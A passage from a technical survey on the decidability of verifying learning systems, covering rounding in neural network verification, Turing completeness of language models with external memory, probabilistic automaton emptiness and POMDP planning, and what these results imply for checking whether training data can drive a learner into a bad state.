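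Rounding can still change the answer, as it did for the valve with threshold c = 1. Henzinger and colleagues report the same effect in neural networks. Jia and Rinard found adversarial inputs for the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic. In other work, whether a network met its specification depended on the number of bits, both in an artificial example and in networks found in practice.

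Verification tools have been slow to account for rounding. Henzinger and colleagues made bit-exact verification up to a thousand times faster than it was with earlier tools, but in 2020 the largest networks verified, with or without rounding, were still far smaller than ordinary image classifiers. In 2026, Alsmann and colleagues still describe current tools as working with idealised real numbers. They see no complexity-theoretic reason for this when the specification is linear, since the problem remains in NP when rounding is included.

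### "Real computers are finite"

People often dismiss undecidability results about neural networks because no real computer has unlimited memory. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) argues that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, which pack a tape into a single unit, would soon run out of digits because hardware limits the precision of each activation. It adds that gradient descent seems unlikely to find such networks. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) likewise treats practical recurrent networks whose units output 0 or 1 as equal in power to finite automata.

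The objection is right that reachability is decidable for any closed loop with a fixed amount of memory, and that proofs relying on infinitely many digits don't apply to such a loop. Its proponents rarely mention the consequence that a finite loop, unlike a Turing machine, has a computable waiting time of N turns.

But an engineer cannot wait 10^4816 turns, and the PSPACE-hardness results suggest that no general shortcut exists. In practice, the engineer needs a proof that fits the particular system, such as one that identifies a set of joint states that excludes the target and that the loop never leaves. Busy Beaver researchers mostly used proofs of this kind. If the target is unreachable, such a set always exists, because the joint states that the loop visits form one, but it may not have a short description.

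The objection also depends on a memory limit fixed in advance, which some learners and many agents built on language models don't have.

### Memory that grows

A learner with 8-bit weights can have unlimited memory if it keeps storing new items. Suppose its replay buffer has no maximum size, and the learner repeatedly removes the oldest transition and sometimes adds more than one at the end. The buffer is then a queue, and a finite program with an unbounded queue, called a Post machine, is as powerful as a Turing machine.

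The queue holds the tape in a circle. To replace a scanned 1 with a 0 and move right, the program removes the 1 from the front and adds a 0 at the back. To move left, it cycles through the whole queue. If the Turing machine takes t steps on s squares, the program takes a number of steps proportional to t · s. Reachability is therefore undecidable with an environment that adds the right transitions, even though every number in the system has 8 bits.

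A buffer of fixed capacity keeps the system finite, but storing a million transitions of 100 bytes each adds 800 million to the exponent in N, the number of states. A buffer that the learner never reads adds nothing to the learner's computing power.

Chung and Siegelmann showed in 2021 that recurrent networks of fixed-precision neurons are as powerful as Turing machines if they can add neurons whenever they need more memory. Each neuron holds a limited number of symbols, so the network stores more by adding neurons instead of adding digits to each neuron.

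Frozen language models with external memory are now the most important case. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model of this kind is a finite automaton. The automaton is large, since a window of 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^19247 possible contents.

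Schuurmans then connected Google's 540-billion-parameter model Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory, a table of named entries that a short program could read and change. One entry holds the next prompt. In each cycle, the program inserts stored values into the prompt, sends it to the model, searches the reply for assignments such as "set entry 42 to 1", and carries them out. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of a universal Turing machine with two symbols. The state and the scanned symbol determine the prompt, so he had to check that the model replied correctly to at most 30 prompts.

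If the table can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide, for every starting content of the table, whether this one frozen model ever reaches the halt instruction. The model's weights, θ, are finite and fixed, and all the unbounded memory is in m.

One could object that the program around the model performs part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) accepts this objection and removes the parser. The model reads from the front of a string and writes to its end, and the string can grow much longer than the model's window. The model follows 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, enough to simulate the same universal machine.

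Whether the string can get longer turns out to be decisive. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, analyse a fixed model together with a fixed *context manager*, the program that chooses which tokens the model receives next. Their results depend on the context manager:

- If it replaces old text with summaries of limited length, the system needs only a constant amount of memory. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that compresses a conversation in this way.
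- If it removes one token from the front of the string for each token added at the end, the string keeps its original length, and the system can use memory proportional to the input.
- If it has richer forms of memory, the system can be as powerful as a Turing machine.

Cui and colleagues add that a context manager that can run Python programs makes the whole system this powerful whichever model it uses. Many current agents can run such programs, so a verifier who studied only the model's weights would miss the source of that power.

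Some papers nevertheless call transformers themselves Turing complete, meaning as powerful as Turing machines. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, provided its context window is long enough. With a window of length s, it can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with memory proportional to s, if s is at least the input length. Only the encoding of each token's position has to change as the window grows. The system is finite for any one window length, so Cui and colleagues would count this as a result about a family of models, not a single deployed model.

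*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision and a fixed position code is not Turing complete, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. On long inputs, the code starts to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so the model cannot give a different correct answer to each of infinitely many ever-longer inputs, as even simple arithmetic requires. This theorem and Li and Wang's apparently opposite one can both be true, because Li and Wang recompute the position code for each window length.

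Qiao and colleagues restore the ability to simulate any Turing machine by adding an external memory. In their agent, one transformer decides whether to continue, another computes the next step, and simple tools read and write the memory. The simulation takes one round per machine step and one more to stop.

They also tested the idea on existing models, using 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations each. On the longest problems, the agents beat the same models working alone by 18 to 35 percentage points. But the agent built on GLM4.5-air still got about one in six of all the problems wrong. A simulation of a Turing machine has to be right at every step, and a proof that suitable weights exist does not mean a trained model has them.

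Numerical precision is hardly the obstacle any more. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives constructions in which the number of bits grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the time or memory the machine uses. For instance, squaring a running time of 2^512 steps raises that double logarithm from 9 to 10. But some resource still has to grow. In all seven constructions of recurrent networks and transformers that Bates compares, the precision, the width of the network or the context window increases with the length of the computation or the memory it needs.

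Disks are also finite at any given moment, but an agent that rents storage as it runs has no limit that a verifier could enter in the formula for N. If the operator sets a storage limit and stops the agent when it reaches that limit, reachability is decidable again. With a limit of one gigabyte, N is about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion.

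## The emptiness problem for probabilistic automata and POMDPs

For a finite closed loop, a program can compute the highest probability of reaching a target if whoever supplies the data sees the whole joint state. A supplier who cannot see it has to choose a sequence of inputs in advance. In that case, no algorithm can decide, for every finite system, whether some sequence of any length reaches the target with probability above a given threshold. This remains true even if every random step is a fair coin toss.

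### States, letters and a threshold

Theorists study this question using *probabilistic finite automata*, or PFAs. A PFA has d states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter has a d × d matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j when the automaton reads that letter. Such a matrix is *stochastic*, meaning that no entry is negative and every row sums to 1. A row vector π gives the probability of starting in each state, and a column vector f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. If M₁, …, Mₘ are the matrices of a word's letters, in order, the automaton accepts the word with probability

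π M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f.

The *emptiness problem* is to decide, given a PFA and a threshold λ, whether no word has an acceptance probability above λ.

For example, suppose a PFA starts in state A and accepts if it ends in state B. The letter 1 moves it from A to B with probability 1/2 and leaves it in B if it is in B. The letter 0 moves it from B to A with probability 1/2 and leaves it in A if it is in A. With A listed first, the matrix of 0 has rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and the matrix of 1 has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). If p is the probability of being in B, the letter r changes p to (p + r)/2, which is also the formula for the valve learner's running average.

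As the automaton reads the word 110, p goes from 0 to 1/2, 3/4 and 3/8. In binary, 3/8 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the word written backwards. After a million letters p can have a million binary digits, although in any single run the automaton is in either A or B. Emptiness is easy to decide for this PFA because reading n ones gives p = 1 − 2^(−n), which exceeds any threshold below 1 when n is large enough.

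The digits of p resemble those that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks use to store a stack. But a stochastic matrix never increases the total difference between two probability vectors, so a PFA, like plain gradient descent, can push symbols but not pop them. It therefore can't run a Turing machine step by step. In the undecidability proofs, the input word encodes an entire computation, and the PFA checks it. Checking any one word takes only matrix multiplication, but there are infinitely many words to check.

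### Post's correspondence problem

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs of the theorem from earlier literature. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) proves it for much smaller automata. The later proof starts from *Post's correspondence problem*, or PCP. Given a list of word pairs (v₁, w₁), …, (vₖ, wₖ), the problem is to decide whether there is a nonempty sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose first words joined in order equal its second words joined in order.

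The Post correspondence problem for the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a) has a solution, because using each pair once in that order spells aba on both sides. The problem is undecidable in general because the pairs can encode the rules of a Turing machine. Both sides then spell out the machine's successive configurations, with the second side one configuration ahead, and the first side can catch up only if the machine halts. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that five pairs are enough for undecidability. Rote found an error in that proof and fixed it by lengthening a block of 1s.

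To translate the problem into matrices, Rote writes the letter a as 11 and b as 12, and reads each word as a decimal fraction. The word aba becomes 0.111211. If |v| is the number of digits in v, joining two words follows the formula

0.v₁v₂ = 0.v₁ + 10^(−|v₁|) · 0.v₂.

Each word v, written in digits, has a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.v, 10^(−|v|)), where |v| is the number of digits. Multiplying the matrices of two words gives the matrix of the joined word. For example, if a is written as 11 and b as 12, the lower left entry of the product for a and ba is 0.11 + 0.01 · 0.1211 = 0.111211.

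The automaton also has to detect whether the two sides are equal. No weighted sum of 0.v and 0.w can do this, but (0.v − 0.w)² can, because it is zero only if they are equal. Rote therefore uses 6 × 6 matrices, which also keep track of the squares of 0.v and 0.w and their product. These matrices still multiply as the word pairs join. With suitable vectors at either end, the matrix product gives the number

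E = 10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)².

If v = w, E is positive. If the words differ, their fractions differ by at least 0.11 · 10^(−|v|), so the squared difference is at least 0.0121 · 10^(−2|v|). This is larger than 10^(−2|v|)/99, so E is negative. For example, the pair (a, ab) alone gives the fractions 0.11 and 0.1112. Their squared difference is 1.44 · 10^(−6), while the positive term is about 1.01 · 10^(−6). For the solution aba, the squared difference is 0 and E is about 10^(−14).

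### Turning the matrices into probabilities

These matrices are not yet stochastic, and the starting vector contains negative numbers. Rote corrects this in four steps:

1. A change of coordinates makes every column sum to 1 without changing E.
2. A seventh state makes every row sum to 1 as well. Some entries may now be negative, but none is below −5.
3. Each matrix C becomes 0.99J + 0.01C, where J is the matrix whose entries are all 1/7. This makes every entry positive. Because the starting vector sums to 0, every term containing J vanishes from the product, and a word of m letters gives 0.01^m · E.
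4. Adding 2 to each entry of the starting vector and dividing by 14 turns it into a probability distribution. This also divides the previous result by 14 and adds 1/7.

The automaton therefore accepts a word of m letters with probability

1/7 + 0.01^m · E/14,

where each letter stands for a word pair. The probability is above 1/7 exactly when E is positive. In the example, the solution exceeds 1/7 by about 7 · 10^(−20).

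The empty word's acceptance probability also exceeds 1/7, although the empty word doesn't count as a solution. Rote excludes it by choosing PCP instances in which one particular pair must come first and can't appear again. He multiplies that pair's matrix into the starting distribution and removes the corresponding letter from the alphabet.

The same step lets Rote keep the automaton fixed and vary only its starting distribution. Matiyasevich and Sénizergues constructed an undecidable family of PCP instances with seven pairs, and Halava, Harju and Hirvensalo observed that only one word in the first pair needs to vary. Rote merges the first pair into the starting distribution, and the other six pairs give six fixed matrices. No algorithm can decide, for every starting distribution, whether this automaton accepts some word with probability greater than 1/7.

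| What varies between instances | States | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Transition matrices and starting distribution | 7 | 4 |
| Starting distribution only | 7 | 6 |
| Transition matrices and starting distribution | 18 | 2 |
| Starting distribution only | 28 | 2 |
| Output values only | 6 | 5 |

The theorem and proof in Rote's 2025 paper give six letters for the fixed seven-state automaton, but the abstract gives five. Five is correct for the version in the last row, where each state has an output value between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting. The corresponding fixed automaton with a single accepting state in his 2024 paper had 11 states and 53 letters. Claus proved that emptiness is decidable for two states. The question is open for three, four and five states, and Rote expects that an undecidability proof would need a completely different method.

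Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved the general theorem in 1969, also by reduction from PCP. Rote found that later authors almost always credit the theorem to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduces Nasu and Honda's proof. Volker Claus gave a second proof in 1981, using products of integer matrices. His proof was largely forgotten, and other researchers rediscovered some of his results.

### Undecidability with a wide margin

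The problem remains undecidable even when the margins are much larger than in the example, where the solution exceeds the threshold by only 7 · 10^(−20). In 1989, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton showed how to translate two-counter machines, for any ε > 0, into PFAs for which either some word has an acceptance probability of at least 1 − ε, or every word has one of at most ε. No algorithm can decide which is the case, so no algorithm can estimate a PFA's highest acceptance probability to within 0.49.

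In their proof, the word spells out a run of the two-counter machine, and the automaton has to check that each counter value follows from the previous one. The main difficulty is checking whether two blocks of n and m letters have the same length, since a finite automaton cannot count them. An idea of Rūsiņš Freivalds from 1981 solves this with coins. The automaton performs four experiments as it reads:

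- in the first, it tosses two coins for each letter of the first block;
- in the second, it tosses two coins for each letter of the second block;
- in the third and fourth, it tosses one coin for each letter of both blocks.

For each experiment, the automaton only has to remember whether every toss so far came up heads. The four experiments come up all heads with probabilities 4^(−n), 4^(−m), 2^(−n−m), and 2^(−n−m). If x = 2^(−n) and y = 2^(−m), the first two probabilities add up to x² + y² and the last two to 2xy. The difference is (x − y)², so the sums are equal exactly when n = m. If n and m differ, the first sum is at least 25 percent larger, and tossing more coins per letter increases the ratio. All heads is rare, but the word can repeat the same run many times, so the automaton can wait until it has enough evidence.

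Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj showed in 2010 how to widen a tiny margin in any PFA. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and the PFA accepts some word with probability x. A larger automaton reads that word n times in a row, having first tossed a coin to decide what to look for. After heads, it succeeds for good if the PFA accepts all n times. After tails, it fails for good if the PFA rejects all n times. Otherwise it starts again with the next block of n copies. With enough blocks, its probability of success approaches

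xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ).

For x = 0.6, this is 60 percent with n = 1 and 98.3 percent with n = 10, and it approaches 1 as n grows. If no word has an acceptance probability above 1/2 in the original automaton, none does in the larger one either. So no algorithm can decide whether a PFA has words with acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Rote gives a version of the construction that works for any threshold and turns a PFA with d states into one with 2d + 3 states.

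Emptiness does become decidable if *every* word's acceptance probability differs from the threshold by at least some known ε. Suppose two prefixes of a word lead to nearly equal probability vectors. Whatever letters follow, the two acceptance probabilities then differ by less than 2ε, so they lie on the same side of the threshold. An accepted word therefore stays accepted when the letters between the ends of the two prefixes are deleted. So no two prefixes of the shortest accepted word lead to vectors that close, which gives a computable limit on its length. This argument doesn't apply to Condon and Lipton's margin, which concerns only the best word and lets other words come arbitrarily close to the threshold.

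### A word is a plan

A PFA is a POMDP whose actions are the letters and in which every state gives the same observation, also called a *blind* POMDP. We add an action, "stop", that moves accepting states to a goal and all other states to a dead end. An agent that performs the actions of a word and then stops reaches the goal with the word's acceptance probability. Since the observations contain no information, a policy can only be a fixed plan or a random choice among plans, and a random choice can't do better than the best plan it includes. Some policy therefore reaches the goal with probability above λ exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above λ.

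Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, used this link to prove that several basic planning questions are undecidable for POMDPs with an unlimited horizon. The questions ask whether some policy, rather than one given learner, exceeds a given threshold when the measure of success is:

- the probability of reaching a goal;
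- the total reward, with or without discounting;
- the average reward per step;
- the probability of avoiding a set of bad states.

### Discounted reward and the cut-off

The exact threshold question is still undecidable with a discount factor γ below 1. To show this, we can change the rewards so that "stop" gives 1 − λ in accepting states and −λ in all others, while every other action gives 0. If a word has m letters and acceptance probability p, performing it and then stopping gives an expected discounted reward of γ^m · (p − λ). Discounting shrinks this reward but doesn't change its sign, so some plan has an expected reward above 0 exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above λ.

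A program can still approximate the best discounted reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Rewards after the first T steps add at most 10 · 0.9^T to the discounted total, which is below 0.01 for T = 66. The program can therefore compare the finitely many deterministic policies for 66 steps, and the best of these comes within 0.01 of the best possible reward over an unlimited horizon. This procedure always finishes, although there may be too many policies to compare one by one in practice.

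A program could also try to settle the threshold question this way, by increasing T until the estimate, with its margin of error, lies entirely above or entirely below the threshold. This works unless the best reward equals the threshold, in which case the program runs forever. In the reduction above, a tie occurs whenever no word has an acceptance probability above λ, because the best reward is then 0, which the agent gets by never stopping. A planner who can accept a loss of 0.01 doesn't need to resolve ties.

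Without discounting, reaching the goal after a million steps counts as much as reaching it after one, so we can't use a discount factor to compute a cut-off beyond which steps can be ignored. Even a rough estimate of the best success probability is uncomputable, because Condon and Lipton's undecidability result holds with a wide margin between the probabilities to be distinguished.

Summaries of these results sometimes omit the distinction. Madani and colleagues first published the results in 1999 and wrote that they also applied to the corresponding approximation problems. Their 2003 paper limits this claim to undiscounted objectives. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (2001) describes the 1999 results as covering "all main rationality criteria". This is correct for the exact threshold questions, but a reader could easily conclude that discounted rewards are as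 hard to approximate as undiscounted ones.

### Where the boundary lies

The following table covers POMDPs with finitely many states and known rational probabilities.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Can a policy exceed a threshold within a fixed number of steps? | Decidable |
| Can a policy reach the goal with positive probability? | Decidable |
| Can a policy reach the goal with probability one? | Decidable |
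| Can a policy reach the goal with probability above a threshold? | Undecidable |
| Can policies reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one? | Undecidable |
| Can a policy visit the goal infinitely often with probability one? | Decidable |
| Can a policy visit the goal infinitely often with positive probability? | Undecidable |
| Can a policy's expected discounted reward exceed a threshold? | Undecidable |
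| What is the best discounted reward, to within a given error? | Computable |
| Can a policy's expected long-run average reward exceed a threshold? | Undecidable |
| Can a finite-memory policy achieve a long-run average of 1, the maximum, with probability one? | Decidable |
| The same, for policies with unlimited memory | Undecidable |
| Can a policy keep the long-run average above a threshold below 1 with probability one? | Undecidable |

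If the number of steps is fixed, a program only has to compare finitely many policies. To decide whether the target can be reached with positive probability, it can again ignore the sizes of the probabilities and search for a path.

To decide whether a PFA accepts some word with probability one, a program only needs to track the set of states the automaton could be in. In the two-state example, the possible sets are {A} and {A, B}. Neither contains only B, so no word has probability one, even though repeated 1s bring the probability as close to one as desired. A PFA with d states has at most 2^d such sets, and *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) lists this problem as PSPACE-complete. By contrast, whether the acceptance probability can get arbitrarily close to one can depend on the exact transition probabilities, as in Gimbert and Oualhadj's construction.

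Exact probabilities can also matter when the question is only whether a probability is positive. Suppose a run must survive infinitely many risks. If the chance of failure is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, the run survives them all with probability about 0.29. If the chance is 1/2 every time, the run survives with probability zero. The same steps are possible in both cases, so a search over possible paths cannot distinguish them. Baier, Bertrand and Größer report in *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (2009) that no algorithm can decide whether some infinite word makes a PFA visit accepting states infinitely often with positive probability. The question is decidable if the probability must be one.

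For long-run averages, the answer can depend on how much memory the policy may use. Chatterjee and Chmelík consider rewards between 0 and 1 and ask whether a policy can achieve an average of 1 with probability one. A finite-memory policy and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain. If the chain keeps returning to a state, it spends a positive fraction of its time there, so any recurring reward below 1 brings the average below 1. A program therefore only has to determine which states recur, without computing how often they do.

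If any finite-memory policy succeeds, then one with at most 2^(3|S|+|A|) memory states also succeeds, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For ten states and two actions, this limit is about four billion. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.

Whether a policy can achieve a long-run average reward of 1 becomes undecidable when policies can have unlimited memory. Such a policy can make rewards below 1 rarer and rarer, so the average can be 1 even if infinitely many of them occur. Whether a policy can achieve an average above a given threshold less than 1 is undecidable even for finite-memory policies. Whether a finite-memory policy can reach the goal with probability above a threshold is also undecidable, because an agent needs only finite memory to carry out any finite word, and the word can be arbitrarily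 long.

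## What carries over from POMDPs to learners

Each undecidable question about PFAs and POMDPs is whether *some* plan succeeds in a given random system. How these questions apply to learners depends on whether the learner is the plan or the system. A designer searching for a learner treats it as the plan. Someone choosing training data treats the learner as the system and the data as the plan. A verifier who has both a learner and its environment isn't searching for a plan. In the following table, every environment is finite, every given learner has finite precision, and λ is a given threshold.

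| What is given | What is missing | Can the probability of reaching the target exceed λ? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The learner | Undecidable |
| The learner, with hidden parameters | The data | Undecidable |
| The learner, with visible parameters | The data | Decidable |
| The learner and the environment | Nothing | Decidable |

### Choosing a learner for an environment

An agent, as Abel and colleagues define it, is a POMDP policy, so whether any agent reaches the goal with probability above λ is the undecidable POMDP question. Requiring the agent to have parameters and an update rule doesn't change the answer. If some word is a successful plan, a learner can store its position in the word as a parameter, which takes 20 bits for a word of a million letters. On each turn it performs the action at that position and then adds one.

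A designer can confirm that a good enough learner exists by searching until they find one, but no general procedure can confirm that none exists. Limiting the learner's size removes this difficulty in principle, because a program could then check every deterministic learner one by one. With 8 bits of memory, two actions and two possible observations, there are 2^4352 of them, or about 10^1310.

Choosing a more cautious measure of success doesn't make the question decidable. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures for POMDPs in which an adversary may choose the transition probabilities within given limits: expected reward, expected reward minus a penalty for variance, the average over the worst fixed share of outcomes, and an exponentially weighted average. For total reward over an unlimited horizon and for long-run average reward,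 the threshold question is undecidable under all four. With discounting, it is undecidable for expected reward and for the average over the worst outcomes, and open for the other two.

The hard instances are strange learning problems, though, because they leave nothing to learn. In a blind POMDP, every state gives the same observation, and the designer knows all the transition probabilities in advance. Reachability might become decidable if observations had to give the learner some information.

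Informative observations are not enough to make reachability decidable. The following original example illustrates this by adapting a device that *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) uses for a different objective. A PFA with a single starting state becomes a POMDP with the same "stop" action as before. Whenever the learner chooses a letter, a fair coin decides whether the automaton reads it or returns to its starting state. A bell rings each time the automaton returns, so the learner then knows the exact state.

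The coin tosses don't depend on the state, so the learner can't infer anything about the automaton's state from not hearing the bell. If the learner gets through a word without hearing the bell and then stops, it reaches the goal with that word's acceptance probability. If the bell rings, the learner can start again. It gets through a ten-letter word with probability 1/1,024 on each attempt, but if it keeps trying, it eventually gets through with probability one. Whatever the learner does, its chance of reaching the goal is at most an average of the acceptance probabilities of the words it might complete. Some learner therefore reaches the goal with probability above λ exactly when some word is accepted with probability above λ, so the question is still undecidable.

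This example is hard because new coin tosses keep changing a state the learner can't see, and the bell signals only that everything is back at the start. In most learning problems, the learner instead gathers evidence about something that stays the same. The results on unknown but unchanging environments show that this difference matters for decidability.

### Choosing data for a learner

Many learners update their parameters randomly. One reason is *stochastic rounding*, which rounds a number up or down at random so that the result equals the number on average. Suppose the valve learner stores its weight w as a single bit, 0 or 1, and rounds stochastically. If one of w and the reward r is 0 and the other is 1, the running average (w + r)/2 is 1/2, so w becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. If w and r are equal, w does not change.

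This learner is the two-state PFA from the discussion of emptiness, with w = 1 in place of state B. After the rewards 1, 1 and 0, the probability that w is 1 is 3/8, which is also the weight that a learner with exact arithmetic would have. Rounding limits the number of digits in the weight, but the probabilities of the possible weights can still have arbitrarily many digits.

Any finite-precision learner with random updates is a PFA in the same way. The states are the settings of its parameters (and of anything else it stores), and the letters are the data items. The matrix for a data item gives the probability that training on it moves the learner from each setting to each other setting. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, also leads to such matrices, as does random exploration if the states include the environment's state.

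Suppose that somebody supplies the data without seeing the parameters, and that some settings are bad, perhaps because they make the policy open the valve. Deciding whether some data sequence brings the learner into a bad setting with probability above λ is almost the emptiness problem. The only difference is that a PFA accepts according to its state at the end of the word, whereas a learner reaches a bad setting if it enters one at any time. An extra data item removes this difference.

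Given any PFA, we construct a learner with one setting for each of the PFA's states and two further settings, "bad" and "safe". It starts with the PFA's starting distribution, and its update rule is as follows:

- For each letter there is a data item that moves the learner among the original settings with the probabilities in that letter's matrix.
- The data item "stop" moves the learner to "bad" from every accepting setting and to "safe" from every other original setting.
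- No data item moves the learner out of "bad" or "safe".

If a data sequence doesn't contain "stop", the learner never enters "bad". If the first "stop" comes after the word u, the learner enters "bad" with exactly the probability that the PFA accepts u, and later data items make no difference. Some data sequence therefore leads to "bad" with probability above the threshold if and only if the PFA accepts some word with probability above the threshold. Since emptiness is undecidable for PFAs, it is also undecidable whether such a data sequence exists.

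Reachability is undecidable even for tiny learners. Rote's theorem for PFAs with seven states and four letters gives learners with nine settings and five data items, so four bits of memory are enough. His fixed automaton gives a single update rule, with nine settings and seven data items, for which reachability is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. For a learner, that distribution is the random initialisation of its parameters.

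Condon and Lipton's wide margin also carries over. Even when a learner is guaranteed to be either one that some data sequence corrupts with probability at least 99% or one that no data sequence corrupts with probability above 1%, no algorithm can always tell which. Testing longer and longer sequences can confirm that a learner is vulnerable, but no procedure can certify every learner that isn't.

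### What the proof assumes about updates

The proof allows any finite random update rule, including an arbitrary table of probabilities, and Rote's tables don't look much like training. In the seven-state construction, every data item gives every original setting a more than 9% chance of moving to any other. Each update is close to drawing a new setting at random, and only slight differences between the probabilities preserve the information about the word.

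Stochastic rounding, by contrast, rounds each updated weight to one of the two nearest representable values. If a learner rounds several weights independently, the probability of each new setting is a product of one probability per weight, but the proof needs matrix rows that can be any distribution. Rounding a gradient step therefore does not directly produce Rote's matrices. The proof leaves open whether ordinary gradient training, with suitable data, can produce other matrices for which the question is undecidable. It cannot do so for a learner with only two settings, because Claus proved that emptiness is decidable for PFAs with two states.

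The randomness also has to be fresh. With a pseudo-random generator, every update is deterministic once the seed is fixed. Suppose the supplier doesn't know the seed, and that the parameters and the generator together have N joint states. Each data sequence then sends every joint state to exactly one other, so it acts as one of at most N^N functions. A program can list the functions that data sequences produce. For each one, it adds up the starting probabilities of the joint states that end in the target. (To count runs that enter the target and leave again, the program first changes the update rule so that no data item leads out of the target.)

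The question about data is therefore decidable for a learner whose only randomness is an unknown seed, although N^N is far too large for anyone to run this program on a real learner. Undecidability requires a source that keeps supplying new random bits, such as hardware noise or a random environment.

### When the supplier sees the parameters

If the supplier sees the joint state before choosing each data item, the problem is a finite MDP and therefore decidable. In the example with a 2-bit weight, the valve opened with probability 25/96 (about 26.0%) under the best plan for such a supplier.

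A supplier who can't see the weight does best with one ordinary reward followed by three risky options. The ordinary reward raises the weight with probability 1/2 and resets it to 0 with probability 1/4. Each risky option raises it with probability 5/8. The first three choices open the valve with probability 25/128. The fourth adds 125/2048, because the first reward may have left the weight at 0. The total is 525/2048, or about 25.6%.

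The difference can be much larger. Suppose a one-bit parameter starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two data items. The first opens the valve if the parameter is 0 and permanently jams it if the parameter is 1. The second does the reverse. A supplier who sees the parameter always opens the valve, while one who doesn't see it has to guess and succeeds half the time.

A supplier who sees the parameters can always ignore them, so the probability computed for that supplier is an upper bound for one who does not see them. If this bound is at most λ, no fixed data sequence gives a probability above λ. A verifier can therefore sometimes certify a learner against an attacker who cannot see the parameters by analysing one who can, even though no algorithm can analyse attackers who cannot see them in every case.

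### Many copies of one learner

Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between two interpretations of an MDP's transition probabilities in *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*. In the *chance* interpretation, a random event moves a single system to one of several states. In the *mass* interpretation, the probabilities are the shares of a large population that go to each state.

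One of their examples is a language test with several problem sets. The organisers know what share of the candidates will get each grade on each set, and they have to give everyone at a sitting the same set. A data supplier is in the same position when it trains many copies of a learner on the same stream of data, each copy with its own coin tosses. For example, the supplier can predict, without looking at any of the copies, that about three eighths of the one-bit valve learners will have weight 1 after the rewards 1, 1 and 0.

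The threshold question for an ordinary MDP is decidable in polynomial time. Tsai and colleagues prove that it becomes undecidable if the transitions describe how shares of a population move between states and each action applies to the whole population. They reduce PFA emptiness to this question, and the proof works even for simple targets such as "at least 30% of the population is in this state". If the population consists of copies of a learner that all receive the same data, no algorithm can decide, for every update rule, whether some data sequence brings 30% of the copies into a bad setting at the same time.

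Tsai and colleagues also give a search procedure for this problem. It works backwards from the target, finding the population shares from which one action leads into the target, then those from which two actions do, and so on. If the starting shares are among them, the target is reachable. The procedure doesn't always find an answer, as the undecidability proof implies, but in tests with three to five states it usually took a few seconds.

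### A given learner in a given environment

Once somebody has fixed both the learner and the environment, there is no plan left to look for. Chatterjee and Chmelík write out the Markov chain that a finite-memory policy and a finite POMDP form together. Let n stand for everything the learner stores, including its parameters. The probability of moving from the joint state (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

Σₐ π(a | n) · P(s′ | s, a) · U(n′ | n, o′, a),

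where π is the policy, P gives the environment's transition probabilities, o′ is the observation in s′, and U is the learner's update rule. Each factor is a known number, so a program can compute every transition probability and then the probability of reaching the target. For the learner with a 2-bit weight and only ordinary rewards, this probability was 2/9.

The verifier works from a description of the whole system, so it includes s in every joint state whether or not the learner can see s. Partial observation limits what the learner can base its actions on. The undecidability of planning in POMDPs therefore doesn't imply that an agent in a partially observable environment can't be verified. The obstacle for a finite loop is the exponential number of joint states.

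Questions about population shares are an exception. Suppose many copies of a learner run in identical environments, and we ask whether the share of copies in a certain state is ever exactly 30%. There is no plan to find here either, but Tsai and colleagues note that reaching a given distribution is as hard as the *Skolem problem*, even in a Markov chain. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a sequence such as the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the terms just before it, ever contains a zero. Nobody knows whether this problem is decidable. A verifier should therefore ask how likely one loop is to ever enter the target, rather than whether the probability of being in a particular state ever takes a certain value.

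### An unknown environment that never changes

In many learning problems the agent can see the state but doesn't know how the environment behaves. A *multiple-environment MDP* models this with a finite list of MDPs that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them is the true environment throughout, but the agent isn't told which.

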